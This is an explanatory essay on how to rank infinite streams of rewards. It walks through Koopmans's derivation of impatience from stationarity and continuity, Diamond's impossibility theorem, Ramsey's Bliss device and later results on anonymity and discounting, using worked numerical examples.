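# Must rational preferences over infinite reward streams be impatient?

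## What does it mean to be patient over an infinite stream of rewards?

An infinite reward stream is an infinite sequence of numbers x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, ...), each measuring how well things go in one period. The entries may be the rewards that a single agent receives year after year, or the average well-being of successive generations; the mathematics is the same for both. How to rank such streams is an old problem in welfare economics and decision theory, and much of the work on it since 1960 has focused on impossibility theorems. These show that no ranking can treat every period alike while also meeting a few other conditions that each look harmless. The economist Tjalling Koopmans proved the earliest such result in 1960, Peter Diamond published a starker one in 1965, and later authors have pared down the assumptions to find which ones cause the impossibility.

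### The axioms

An *ordering* of streams is a transitive ranking, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. An ordering is *complete* if it compares every pair of streams. For example, suppose x is at least as good as y exactly when x's reward is at least as high as y's in every period. This ordering places (2, 2, 2, ...) above (1, 1, 1, ...), but it is incomplete because it doesn't rank (3, 0, 0, 0, ...) against (0, 1, 1, 1, ...).

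A *welfare function* assigns a real number to each stream, with higher numbers for better streams. For example, one welfare function weights the periods by 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and adds up the results. It assigns 2 to (1, 1, 1, ...) and 3 to (3, 0, 0, ...). Every welfare function yields a complete ordering, since any two real numbers are comparable. But some complete orderings can't be represented by any welfare function, and much of the later argument depends on this.

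The basic axiom of equal treatment is *finite anonymity*, under which swapping the rewards of finitely many periods leaves a stream equally good. For example, (5, 1, 2, 2, 2, ...) and (1, 5, 2, 2, 2, ...) are equally good. *Future-blindness and the product topology* (Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo, 2026) takes up Diamond's remark that equal treatment is an extreme form of patience, because a reward then counts the same whatever its date. The axiom is easy to satisfy on its own. As *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) points out, a function that gives every stream the same number satisfies it, but such a function is of no use to a planner.

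Finite anonymity therefore has to be combined with another axiom, usually one requiring that more reward is better. *Strong Pareto* makes a stream strictly better whenever one period gains and none loses, so (1, 2, 1, 1, ...) beats (1, 1, 1, 1, ...). *Weak Pareto* makes it strictly better when every period gains, so (2, 2, 2, ...) beats (1, 1, 1, ...), but it allows a tie between (1, 2, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 1, 1, 1, ...). The version in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) also rules out ranking a stream below another that it matches or exceeds in every period. Finite anonymity and strong Pareto together settle pairs that neither settles alone. For example, (0, 3, 1, 1, ...) is better than (2, 0, 1, 1, ...), because swapping its first two rewards gives (3, 0, 1, 1, ...), which is equally good by finite anonymity and better than (2, 0, 1, 1, ...) by strong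 Pareto. *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (Pivato and Fleurbaey, 2024), a survey of the recent literature, traces the impossibility results mainly to the tension between Pareto and anonymity, or between Pareto and an aversion to inequality.

*Stationarity* requires that if two streams share their first reward, deleting it and moving the rest one period earlier does not change their ranking. Someone who prefers (7, 0, 4, 0, 0, ...) to (7, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...) must therefore prefer (0, 4, 0, 0, ...) to (1, 1, 0, 0, ...). An agent can satisfy stationarity without treating all periods equally, for example by giving each period nine tenths of the weight of the one before.

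The last axiom, *continuity*, is the most technical. It requires that if x is strictly better than y, then every stream close enough to x is also better than y. An agent that ranks streams by the first reward and looks at the second only to break ties violates this axiom. It prefers (1, 5, 0, 0, ...) to (1, 0, 0, 0, ...), but lowering the 1 in the first stream by any amount reverses that preference.

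Whether a preference is continuous depends on which streams count as "close". The usual measure is the *sup metric*, on which the distance between two streams is the largest difference in any single period. The streams (1, 1, 1, ...) and (1.01, 1.01, 1.01, ...) are then only 0.01 apart, although their differences add up to infinity. Andrade and colleagues illustrate what this choice of metric involves with a stream that has a 1 in period i and 0 everywhere else. Its sup distance from (0, 0, 0, ...) is 1 however large i is, so delaying the reward does not bring the stream any closer to one with no reward. They quote the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson's remark that a continuity assumption "also reflects a value judgement". Sup-metric continuity does not guarantee patience, though, because discounted sums also satisfy it.

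### Where the plain sum breaks down

If there are only T periods, the conditions don't conflict, because ranking streams by their total reward satisfies all of them. The ranking is complete because any two totals can be compared. It satisfies finite anonymity because the order of addition doesn't matter, and strong Pareto (hence weak Pareto) because raising any reward raises the total. It satisfies stationarity because deleting a first reward that two streams share changes both totals by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged. It is continuous because changing each reward by at most ε changes the total by at most Tε.

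These arguments no longer hold when T grows without limit. The streams (1, 1, 1, ...) and (2, 2, 2, ...) both sum to infinity, so the sum ranks them as equal, even though (2, 2, 2, ...) is better at all times, as Ord (2025) observes in *Evaluating the Infinite*. This violates weak Pareto, the mildest of the requirements that more be better. Other streams have no total. For example, the running sums of (1, −1, 1, −1, ...) alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The bound of T times ε also grows without limit, so it no longer secures continuity. A commentator on Koopmans, in the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, said that a planner with a finite horizon can leave utility undiscounted, but that with an infinite horizon there is no utility function to maximise.

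Even if nothing lasts forever, stopping the calculation at a very large T does not remove the need to consider later periods, because nobody knows the end date. A planner who stops at T must still decide how much to leave behind in case the world carries on, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) argues that any defence of that amount needs a view of what happens after T. Ord adds that infinities still arise unless the agent is absolutely certain that the future is finite, and that sometimes even this certainty is not enough. If the world has a constant chance h of ending in each period, its expected duration is 1/h periods. For an agent who does not know h and spreads belief evenly over every value between 0 and some upper limit, the expected duration is the average of 1/h over that range, which is infinite.

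### Three things called impatience

The standard way to avoid infinite totals is to discount later rewards. A *discount factor* is a number below 1 by which one multiplies each period's weight to get the weight of the next. With a factor of 0.9, the stream (1, 1, 1, ...) is worth 10 and (2, 2, 2, ...) is worth 20, and any stream of bounded rewards has a finite total. But over long periods, discounting gives later rewards very little weight. Lauwers reproduces a calculation by Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber of how much a dollar must return for investing it to be better than consuming it now. If the return comes 1,000 years from now, it must be about 1.09 million dollars at an annual factor of 0.9862 (a discount rate of 1.4 per cent), and about 372 billion dollars at 0.9737 (2.7 per cent).

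Economists call such an agent impatient, but they also use the word for an agent who strictly prefers to receive the better of two unequal rewards first, and so ranks (5, 1, 2, 2, ...) above (1, 5, 2, 2, ...). *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) uses the word in this second sense and derives the preference, for broad classes of streams, from continuity, stationarity and a few other postulates. An agent can have this preference without a constant discount factor, for example by weighting successive rewards by 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

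Impatience can also mean neglecting the distant future. Andrade and colleagues give a definition due to Donald Brown and Lucinda Lewis, who called this myopia. Suppose an agent strictly prefers x to y, and let z be any bounded stream of bonuses. The agent is myopic if there is always a date N such that it still prefers x when y receives only the bonuses after N, or only those after any later date. N may depend on all three streams. Myopia is much more severe if one fixed N works in every case, because then nothing after N ever counts.

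With bounded rewards, discounting implies both a preference for getting the better reward first and neglect of the distant future. For example, at a discount factor of 0.9, if the discounted sum of x exceeds that of y by one point, adding 100 to y in every period after the 66th does not close the gap. But an agent can prefer the better reward first without neglecting the distant future. It could score each stream that settles to a constant level by adding that level to the stream's discounted sum. The agent would still want the better of two rewards early, but a permanent bonus of 100 would add at least 100 to the score no matter how late it began.

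The theorems concern different members of this group, which is a good reason to reserve the word "impatience" for Koopmans's sense, the preference about order. Koopmans's later work derives a constant discount factor from stronger postulates. *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond 1965) explores what several sets of axioms imply about impatience, but its famous theorem is that no complete, continuous and strongly Paretian ordering can satisfy finite anonymity. An agent can violate finite anonymity by wanting the better reward later as well as by wanting it sooner, so deriving impatience from that theorem requires a further step.

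The way closeness between streams is measured can build in neglect of the future. Besides the sup metric, Diamond used the *product topology*, in which a sequence of streams approaches a limit whenever the reward in each period does. A single reward of 1 moved ever later then approaches (0, 0, 0, ...), so anyone whose preferences are continuous in this sense must treat the reward as negligible once it is far enough away. Andrade and colleagues proved that this kind of continuity goes with a neglect more extreme than myopia, in which rewards beyond some finite date cannot affect a strict preference between two streams, however large they are. Assuming this continuity therefore means assuming most of what an opponent of discounting would dispute.

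### Why anyone would want equal treatment

The ethical case is older than the theorems. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) asked how far a utilitarian should consider posterity when its interests conflict with those of living people, and answered that the time at which someone lives "cannot affect the value of his happiness from a universal point of view". He made an exception only for uncertainty, since we are less sure how present actions will affect later people, or whether those people will exist at all. This uncertainty does not reduce the worth of a future person's happiness if that person exists.

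Sidgwick's argument was about different people, and it is less clear whether it carries over to one agent's successive rewards. Sidgwick did notice the parallel, though. If a utilitarian has to explain why people should give up their own happiness for the greater happiness of someone else, an egoist may fairly have to explain why people should give up a present pleasure for a greater one in the future. Sidgwick did not press the point, on the ground that, according to common sense, people don't need to be given reasons for pursuing their own interest.

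The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey made equal treatment a working assumption of economics. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he asked how much of its income a nation should save, and called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible", saying it "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". The paper does, however, include a discount rate in some of its later calculations. Ramsey also seems to discount the future in an earlier after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favours the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was expressing a personal discount rate in the talk and discussing the public one in the paper. If that is right, Ramsey's criticism applies to planners, and condemning discounting by a single agent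 requires Sidgwick's parallel or a similar argument.

Ramsey knew that an undiscounted sum of enjoyment over an endless future would be infinite, so he minimised the total shortfall from a benchmark, B, instead. B, which he called Bliss, is the highest rate of enjoyment that the community can reach or approach. If B is 8, the stream (5, 7, 8, 8, 8, ...) falls short by 3 and then by 1, a total of 4, while (2, 8, 8, 8, ...) falls short by 6. Both streams sum to infinity, but the first is better by 2, with every period given equal weight.

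The resulting rule requires large sacrifices. In Ramsey's own example, a family with £500 a year should save about £300, which he conceded was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Kenneth Arrow later used such sacrifices to argue for discounting. As Lauwers reports the argument, equal treatment can require the first generation to give up almost everything for a perpetual stream of benefits, which most people find too much to ask of anyone.

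Ramsey's device also applies to fewer streams than the example suggests. It needs streams that reach Bliss, or approach it fast enough for the total shortfall to be finite. With B at 8, both (1, 1, 1, ...) and (2, 2, 2, ...) fall infinitely short, and the original difficulty returns. In other settings no best plan exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example, which it attributes to David Gale, in which all generations must live off one cake that neither spoils nor grows. Each extra bite is worth less than the last, so evening out any unequal division improves it. But the only equal division among infinitely many generations gives nobody anything, which is the worst plan of all. An agent in this position might still be able to say which of any two plans is better, and the theorems deal with such comparisons rather than with finding the best plan.

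Over a finite horizon, summing rewards gives a complete, continuous ranking that treats all periods alike and responds to every gain. No ranking over an infinite horizon has all of these properties. Asheim (2010), in *Intergenerational Equity*, describes the choice as one between leaving some pairs of streams unranked and compromising on equal treatment or on sensitivity to each generation. Which property must an agent give up to avoid discounting, and do coherent undiscounted preferences over infinite streams exist without it?

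## How did Koopmans derive impatience from stationarity and continuity?

One common defence of discounting treats impatience as a taste that needs no further justification. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk had proposed that people prefer to bring future satisfactions forward in time. In 1960 Koopmans attempted a stronger defence by asking whether this preference follows from assumptions that do not mention it.

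He supposed that a welfare function W ranks all streams, which he called programmes, and imposed five postulates on it. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* sets them out as formulas. Two of them are continuity, in the sup metric, and stationarity. The other three are as follows:

- Sensitivity requires that changing the first reward alone sometimes changes W.
- Non-complementarity requires that the ranking of two first rewards does not depend on what follows them, and that the ranking of two continuations does not depend on the first reward they share.
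- The last postulate is that a best and a worst programme exist.

Koopmans stated stationarity for one particular first reward, and his non-complementarity requirement extends it to all others. The axiom economists now call stationarity therefore combines two of his requirements, as Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020) point out in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*.

None of the five postulates favours early rewards over late ones. If the horizon is finite, the plain sum of rewards meets the corresponding conditions and treats every period alike, so any impatience has to come from applying the postulates to infinite streams.

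### A recursion from stationarity

Suppose that two continuations are equally good. By stationarity, they remain equally good when the agent puts the same reward a in front of both. To score the stream (a, x₂, x₃, ...), it is therefore enough to know a and the single number W(x₂, x₃, ...). No other fact about the continuation matters. Let g(a, U) be the score of any stream that begins with a and continues with a stream of score U. Then

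W(x₁, x₂, x₃, ...) = g(x₁, W(x₂, x₃, ...)).

Zdun (2023) gives this derivation in *Remarks on a linearization of Koopmans recursion*. The formula applies again to the continuation, so W(x₁, x₂, x₃, ...) also equals g(x₁, g(x₂, W(x₃, x₄, ...))), and so on for any number of periods. g rises with U because a better continuation makes a better stream.

For example, discounting at a factor of 0.9 gives g(x, U) = 0.1x + 0.9U if utility is scaled so that the constant stream (c, c, c, ...) scores c. But g need not be a weighted average. Becker and Boyd (2002), in *Recursive Utility*, survey a wider family of rules in which the agent's impatience varies with its path of consumption. Economists wanted such rules partly because fixed discount factors have odd results in models with many households. Unless all the factors are equal, the most patient household ends up with all the capital, and the others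 spend their wages servicing their debts.

### Where impatience appears

The derivation of impatience is short if rewards are numbers between 0 and 1 and W satisfies strong Pareto. We can compare (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) with (1, 0, 1, 1, ...), the same stream with its first two rewards swapped.

By continuity, some constant stream is exactly as good as (0, 1, 1, 1, ...), because the score of (c, c, c, ...) rises without jumps as c goes from 0 to 1. By strong Pareto, the matching c must be below 1. If it is 0.9, for example, then (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) is exactly as good as (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, ...). By stationarity, the two streams are still equally good after a 1 is put in front of both, so (1, 0, 1, 1, ...) is exactly as good as (1, 0.9, 0.9, ...). By strong Pareto, (1, 0.9, 0.9, ...) is better than (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, ...), which is as good as (0, 1, 1, 1, ...). So the agent strictly prefers (1, 0, 1, 1,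 ...), which has the 1 first, to (0, 1, 1, 1, ...).

The same steps work for any two rewards a < b if every later reward is b. Asheim and colleagues note that this ranking follows from part (a) of Koopmans's Theorem 1 and meets his definition of impatience.

Koopmans claimed impatience only for broad classes of streams, so the HET Website goes too far in saying that his postulates make it unavoidable for all streams.

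*Stationary Utility and Time Perspective*, a 1962 discussion paper by Diamond, Koopmans and Williamson that was published in 1964, widens the range with the idea of *time perspective*. According to HET Website, a welfare function has time perspective if the difference in score between two streams shrinks when both move one period later and the same reward goes in front. Whether this holds depends on the scale of W, since rescaling W can change the size of the differences without changing the ranking.

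Time perspective implies impatience for certain continuations. Let b be the better of two rewards and a the worse, and let z be a continuation that is better than receiving a forever and worse than receiving b forever. Putting b in front of z raises its score, W(z), by some amount A, and putting a in front lowers it by some amount B. The scores of z and (a, z) therefore differ by B. Putting b in front of both shrinks this difference, so (b, a, z) scores more than W(z) + A − B. Similarly, the scores of z and (b, z) differ by A, and putting a in front of both shrinks this difference, so (a, b, z) scores less than W(z) + A − B. Therefore, (b, a, z) is better than (a, b, z).

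Outside that range, impatience can fail. Consider an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and whose recursion is

g(x, U) = U/2 + x²/4 + xU²/4.

This agent satisfies all five postulates and strong Pareto, and it has time perspective. The stream (1, 1, 1, ...) scores 1 and (0, 0, 0, ...) scores 0. Suppose the agent will receive 1 in every period from the third on, and can choose to receive 0.1 in either the first or the second period, with 0 in the other. Taking the 0.1 in the first period gives g(0.1, g(0, 1)) = g(0.1, 0.5) = 0.25875. Taking it in the second gives g(0, g(0.1, 1)) = g(0, 0.5275) = 0.26375, so the agent prefers to wait.

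This happens because the last term of g makes a reward worth more when the stream immediately after it is better. If only zeros follow, taking the reward first scores 0.0025 and taking it second scores 0.00125, so the agent prefers to take it first. The 1960 postulates therefore do not make an agent impatient in general, but they do rule out indifference to every swap of two rewards, which is enough to exclude finite anonymity.

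### From the recursion to a discounted sum

In 1972 Koopmans replaced non-complementarity with a stronger condition, *independence*, which also requires that the ranking of rewards in the first two periods not depend on later rewards. The agent that saves its 0.1 until just before good times violates this condition, because its ranking of (0.1, 0) against (0, 0.1) changes with later rewards.

The 1972 theorem, as Lauwers states it, concerns complete orderings of bounded streams. If such an ordering satisfies continuity, sensitivity, independence, stationarity and monotonicity (raising rewards never makes a stream worse), then the following welfare function represents it:

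W(x) = (1 − α)[u(x₁) + αu(x₂) + α²u(x₃) + ...].

Here u is a continuous function that never falls as the reward rises, and α is a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. The axioms do not determine the value of α or the shape of u. Moving the better of two rewards from the second period to the first, in exchange for the other, always increases the value of the stream if u assigns the two rewards different values. The gain is (1 − α)² times the difference in u, which is always positive but can be arbitrarily small because α can be arbitrarily close to 1.

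Independence is a strong assumption. Lauwers reports that Koopmans considered it unrealistic and thought it served mainly to make the investigation easier.

Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a streamlined proof of the formula. They first assume only that trade-offs between the first two periods do not depend on rewards in later periods. Stationarity extends this independence to periods two and three, then to periods three and four, and so on. A theorem by the economist William Gorman then implies that the score of a stream that eventually becomes constant is a sum, with one term for each period up to some date and one for the constant tail. Stationarity also requires that postponing everything by one period leaves the ranking unchanged, so each period's term must be the previous period's term multiplied by a fixed positive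 number ρ.

ρ could still be 1, which would mean no discounting, or more than 1, which would give later periods greater weight. Let D be the increase in score when the first period's reward rises from 0 to 1. If ρ were 1, raising the first n rewards of (0, 0, 0, ...) to 1 would add nD to the score. But by monotonicity the result cannot be better than (1, 1, 1, ...), whose score is only a finite amount above that of (0, 0, 0, ...). If D were positive, nD would exceed that amount for large enough n, so D would have to be zero and the agent would not care about rewards at all. If ρ were more than 1, the total gain would grow even faster. The total stays bounded only if ρ is below 1, in which case it never exceeds D/(1 − ρ).

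So the discount factor is below 1 because the weights on infinitely many periods must add up to a finite total. The argument does not assume that the present is more attractive than the future.

The derivation relies on monotonicity over infinite streams. Bleichrodt and colleagues describe an agent with ρ greater than 1 whose score for a constant stream is u/(1 − ρ), which is defined even though the weighted sum does not converge. This agent satisfies the other conditions but violates monotonicity. Because 1 − ρ is negative, it prefers cake to bread for any finite number of days but bread to cake for an infinite lifetime.

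Their paper also repairs two defects in Koopmans's analysis. Koopmans never specified exactly which streams the agent ranks, and his postulates unintentionally imply that u is bounded. If u were unbounded, some streams would have infinite discounted sums, such as one whose u-values double every period when the discount factor is 0.9. These streams would all rank above every stream with a finite sum. Koopmans also assumed that the scores fill an interval without gaps, so there would have to be a boundary score, belonging to either the best finite-sum stream or the worst infinite-sum stream. But any finite-sum stream can be improved by raising its first reward, and any infinite-sum stream can be made worse by slightly lowering one of its positive rewards. No boundary score exists, so no stream can have an infinite sum and u must be bounded.

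Bleichrodt and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent rank only streams whose discounted sums are finite. To pick out those streams without mentioning discounting, they use a condition called *tail robustness*. If a stream is better than some constant stream, it must remain better when the constant reward replaces every reward after a sufficiently late date, and likewise if it is worse. This comes close to assuming that the distant future hardly matters, which an opponent of discounting would reject. But for bounded streams, where rewards have a floor and a ceiling, monotonicity can replace tail robustness, so the neglect of the distant future is a conclusion of the theorem.

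### Which axiom does the work?

The earlier proof used continuity to obtain a constant stream exactly as good as (0, 1, 1, 1, ...). But stationarity produces a weak kind of impatience even without continuity. Asheim and colleagues credit this result to the economist Bhaskar Dutta, who published it in 2008.

Let x = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and y = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Each is the other with one reward added in front, so x = (1, y) and y = (0, x). Assume strong Pareto and stationarity, and that the agent can compare x with y. Suppose y is at least as good as x. By stationarity, adding a 1 in front of both preserves the ranking, so (1, y), which is x, is at least as good as (1, x). By strong Pareto, (1, x) is strictly better than (0, x), which is y. So x is strictly better than y, which contradicts the supposition. The agent must therefore prefer x, the stream in which each 1 comes a period earlier.

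An agent can avoid the proof's conclusion only by giving up one of the two axioms or declining to compare the streams. But the conclusion is limited. Turning y into x means swapping the rewards of infinitely many pairs of periods, which finite anonymity does not cover, so an agent could be indifferent to every finite swap and still prefer x. Asheim and colleagues mention a ranking with these properties, an infinite-horizon version of undiscounted utilitarianism that satisfies stationarity, strong Pareto and finite anonymity. It leaves some pairs of streams unranked, and even if one fills in the missing comparisons, no welfare function represents the result.

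Strong Pareto conflicts with finite anonymity, or neutrality towards finite swaps, for every welfare function, stationary or not. Asheim and colleagues therefore replace strong Pareto with *restricted dominance*, which requires only that lowering the first reward of a constant stream makes it worse. They also weaken continuity to *limited discontinuity*, which requires only that W(c, c, c, ...) has no jumps over some range of reward levels, however narrow. They prove in Proposition 2 that no monotone welfare function satisfies restricted dominance, limited discontinuity, stationarity and finite anonymity.

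The proof again matches a stream with a constant one. Let a < b lie within the range that has no jumps. The score of (a, b, b, ...) is at least that of (a, a, a, ...) and below that of (b, b, b, ...), so for some c below b the streams (a, b, b, ...) and (c, c, c, ...) are equally good. By stationarity, they remain equally good with c added in front of both, so (c, a, b, b, ...) is as good as (c, c, c, ...), and therefore as good as (a, b, b, ...). By finite anonymity, (a, c, b, b, ...) is as good as (c, a, b, b, ...), and therefore as good as (a, b, b, b, ...). Both of these streams start with a, so by stationarity (c, b, b, ...) is as good as (b, b, b, ...). But c is lower than b, so this violates restricted dominance.

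Dropping either finite anonymity or stationarity removes the conflict. Discounted sums meet all the conditions except finite anonymity. A function that scores each stream by its worst reward is anonymous and continuous and satisfies restricted dominance, but it isn't stationary, because it ranks (1, 1, 1, ...) above (0, 0, 0, ...) but ties (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) with (0, 0, 0, 0, ...). An agent that scores a stream by its long-run level can be both stationary and anonymous, but only by ignoring every gain or loss that lasts for a finite time.

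This left the role of continuity unsettled. Asheim and colleagues conjectured that the impossibility would hold even without limited discontinuity. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (October 2026) disproved the conjecture by constructing a function in *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance*.

For each threshold in a list, their function counts the periods in which the reward is below that threshold. The thresholds are the fractions between 0 and 1, in a fixed order that begins 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 3/4, 1/4. A count may be infinite. The better of two streams is the one with the lower count at the first threshold where their counts differ. For example, (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, ...) is better than (0.4, 0.7, 0.7, ...) because it has no rewards below 1/2 and the other stream has one.

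Dubey and colleagues use nested intervals to record a comparison with infinitely many stages in a single real number, W. They give each possible count its own interval between 0 and 1, with larger counts further to the right. A count of 0 gets the interval from 1/4 to 3/8, a count of 1 gets 7/16 to 15/32, and an infinite count gets 3/4 to 7/8. The count for the first threshold determines an interval, the count for the second determines a smaller interval inside it, and so on. The intervals shrink to a single point, and W is minus that point. For example, W is −2/7 for (1, 1, 1, ...) and −6/7 for (0, 0, 0, ...).

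The function satisfies strong anonymity because rearranging the periods, even infinitely many of them, does not change any count. It satisfies stationarity because putting the same reward in front of two streams adds the same 0 or 1 to each pair of counts, and adding 1 to an infinite count leaves it infinite, so the order of the streams stays the same. It satisfies restricted dominance because some fraction lies between a and b whenever a < b, and (a, b, b, ...) has one reward below that fraction while (b, b, b, ...) has none. More generally, the function increases with any gain in a period whose reward was below the stream's long-run floor (its limit inferior).

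This function is a poor way to make decisions. It ranks (0.49, 1, 1, 1, ...) below (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, ...) because 1/2 happens to come first on the list. It also violates weak Pareto, since it ties (1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...) with (0, 0, 0, ...) even though the former is better in every period. They tie because both have infinitely many rewards below every threshold. But the function is an explicit rule, and its existence proves that a welfare function with some sensitivity can satisfy both stationarity and finite anonymity, once one gives up even the weak continuity of Proposition 2.

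The function violates that continuity because it jumps at every constant stream whose reward is a fraction on the list. For example, the stream (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, ...) has no rewards below 1/2, whereas (0.4999, 0.4999, 0.4999, ...) has infinitely many. The first stream would still rank higher than the second even with its first million rewards replaced by zeros.

Asheim and colleagues identify the match between (a, b, b, ...) and (c, c, c, ...) as the crux of their proof. An agent that accepts this match treats a loss in one period as exactly as bad as some smaller loss in every period. An agent that adds up rewards without discounting will reject it, because a permanent loss, however slight, eventually outweighs any one-time loss. Continuity is therefore a substantive assumption, since even on a narrow range of constant streams it commits the agent to trading reward in one period against reward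 in every period at a finite rate.

HET Website emphasizes sensitivity instead, interpreting it as an ethical safeguard against starving one generation for tiny gains to all later ones. Koopmans's postulate is much weaker. It requires only that changing the first reward sometimes matters when the rest of the stream stays fixed, and an agent that doesn't discount can satisfy this. The safeguard comes from combining sensitivity with continuity.

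### Is stationarity a demand of reason?

The case for stationarity depends on two other properties. An agent is *time-consistent* if, after the first part of a plan has gone as expected, it still ranks the remaining options as it did when it made the plan. It is *time-invariant* if it applies the same rule to the stream ahead at every date. As Asheim and colleagues note, any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third, so an agent that violates stationarity must also violate at least one of the other two.

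Suppose an agent weights successive rewards by 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and can have either 5 in period two or 12 in period three. In period one it prefers the 12, because 12/9 is more than 5/4. When period two arrives, a time-invariant agent restarts its weights at 1. The 5 now counts in full and the 12 counts as 3, so the agent abandons its plan and takes the 5. It could remain consistent by keeping the original weights of 1/4 and 1/9, but its rule for ranking the same two prospects would then depend on the date.

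For other rules, consistency has a stranger consequence. Suppose an agent scores a stream by its worst reward and, to stay consistent, counts past rewards too. After one very bad period, it is indifferent among all futures in which no reward is lower than that period's.

Bleichrodt and colleagues say they know of no other preference condition that is as simple and appealing as stationarity and has such powerful implications. They also call it the most critical empirical condition in Koopmans's model, since people often violate it. Those violations led economists to develop hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls with delay. They also count against treating stationarity as something that every agent already accepts on reflection, though they don't show that people are right to violate it.

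Asheim and colleagues have a more direct objection. If an agent cares about the present and is also stationary, less sensitivity remains for the future. In the recursion g(x, U) = 0.1x + 0.9U, the first period takes a tenth of the total weight and leaves nine tenths for the continuation. Stationarity then makes the second period take a tenth of what is left, and so on, so that the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and onwards. Equal weights would require the first period to take nothing, and then every period would take nothing. (Their paper goes on to prove that continuity, strong Pareto and stationarity together make the far future irrelevant to comparisons between converging streams.)

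They also deny that an agent whose preferences aren't stationary is irrational. Such an agent may know that it will be tempted to abandon its plans, and it can choose the best plan that it will actually carry out. This reply is reasonable, but choosing plans this way can create its own problems. When Asheim and colleagues apply two non-stationary rules to Ramsey's model of saving, planning becomes a game between successive decision-makers, with several equilibria. Under one of the rules, which gives the most weight to the worst-off generations, there is an equilibrium in which the capital stock shrinks towards zero. Each generation accepts the decline because it can't prevent it on its own.

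On balance, the argument from consistency seems to me weaker than it first appears, at least as an argument for impatience.

Ranking streams by their undiscounted total also satisfies stationarity when the totals are finite, so an agent can be consistent and time-invariant without being impatient. Impatience follows only when the agent must also rank every infinite stream on one continuous scale.

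### Koopmans on his own result

The theorem conflicted with Koopmans's own ethical views. Lauwers quotes him as admitting to "an ethical preference for neutrality" between generations. In his paper for the Pontifical Academy of Sciences study week, Koopmans wrote that he would welcome a unit increase in consumption per worker equally in any future decade, however many people were alive in it: "Mere numbers do not give one generation an edge over another". He gave up neutrality because his earlier work had shown that no welfare function on all paths could be neutral about timing and also satisfy his other postulates.

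Even then, Koopmans looked for a way to keep neutrality, and he found one in Ramsey's device of ranking only some paths. Ramsey had measured shortfalls from Bliss, but Koopmans's model had a steadily growing population, so he used the golden rule path instead, the steady growth path with the highest consumption per worker. Paths that approach it fast enough can be ranked neutrally, and he argued that the others are clearly inferior. *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality* quotes Tapan Mitra, one of the three economists behind Proposition 2, describing Koopmans as "quite uncomfortable with the result" of 1960.

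By his 1975 Nobel lecture, Koopmans was readier to defend discounting. He called its effect on distant generations "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin," arguing that a positive discount rate merely denies them a permanently higher level of consumption, which they could have only if people alive now consumed substantially less.

Lauwers objects that this kind of defence assumes later generations will be no worse off than earlier ones, and gives an example in which discounting leads to ruin. A society lives off a forest. If it cuts at a sustainable rate, every generation gets 0.25. Alternatively, n generations can hold back and get 0.1 each, and the next n can cut at full capacity and get 1 each. The forest then dies, and everyone afterwards gets 0. On a scale where a constant stream scores its own level, the second plan's discounted score is about 0.3025 for the best choice of n, compared with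 0.25 for sustainable cutting, so discounting favours destroying the forest. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best n is about 79, and the forest dies after about 158 generations. A more patient society with a factor of 0.999 would still destroy it, but after about 1,600 generations.

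## Why can no continuous ordering treat all periods equally?

Koopmans used stationarity to derive impatience. Five years later, Diamond published an impossibility theorem that does not assume stationarity. It shows that no complete ordering of streams with rewards between 0 and 1 satisfies finite anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity in the sup metric. Lauwers notes that Diamond credited the result to the economist Menahem Yaari.

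Any two of the three axioms can hold together. A discounted sum satisfies strong Pareto and continuity. Scoring each stream by its lowest reward (or by the infimum, for a stream such as (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) that has no lowest reward) satisfies finite anonymity and continuity. Svensson (1980) proved in *Equity Among Generations* that some complete orderings satisfy both finite anonymity and strong Pareto.

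The theorem also needs preferences to be continuous on the worse side, meaning that if y is better than x, then y is also better than every stream close enough to x. The proof depends on how we measure closeness, and it is easier with the product topology.

### Moving one reward into the distance

In the product topology, streams converge when the reward in each period converges, so a stream with a single 1 approaches (0, 0, 0, ...) as the 1 moves later. Strong Pareto makes (1, 0, 0, ...) better than (0, 0, 0, ...), and continuity then makes it better than a stream whose only 1 comes late enough. But swapping the rewards of two periods turns one of these single-1 streams into the other, so finite anonymity makes them equally good, which contradicts the strict ranking.

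This proof needs much less than strong Pareto, only that the agent prefers (1, 1, 1, ...) to (0, 0, 0, ...). A stream of n ones followed by zeros approaches (1, 1, 1, ...) as n grows, so for some n, say 50, the agent must prefer 50 ones followed by zeros to (0, 0, 0, ...). Now put m zeros in front of the 50 ones. As m grows, the result approaches (0, 0, 0, ...), so the agent must prefer having its 50 ones now to having them after a long enough delay, which violates finite anonymity.

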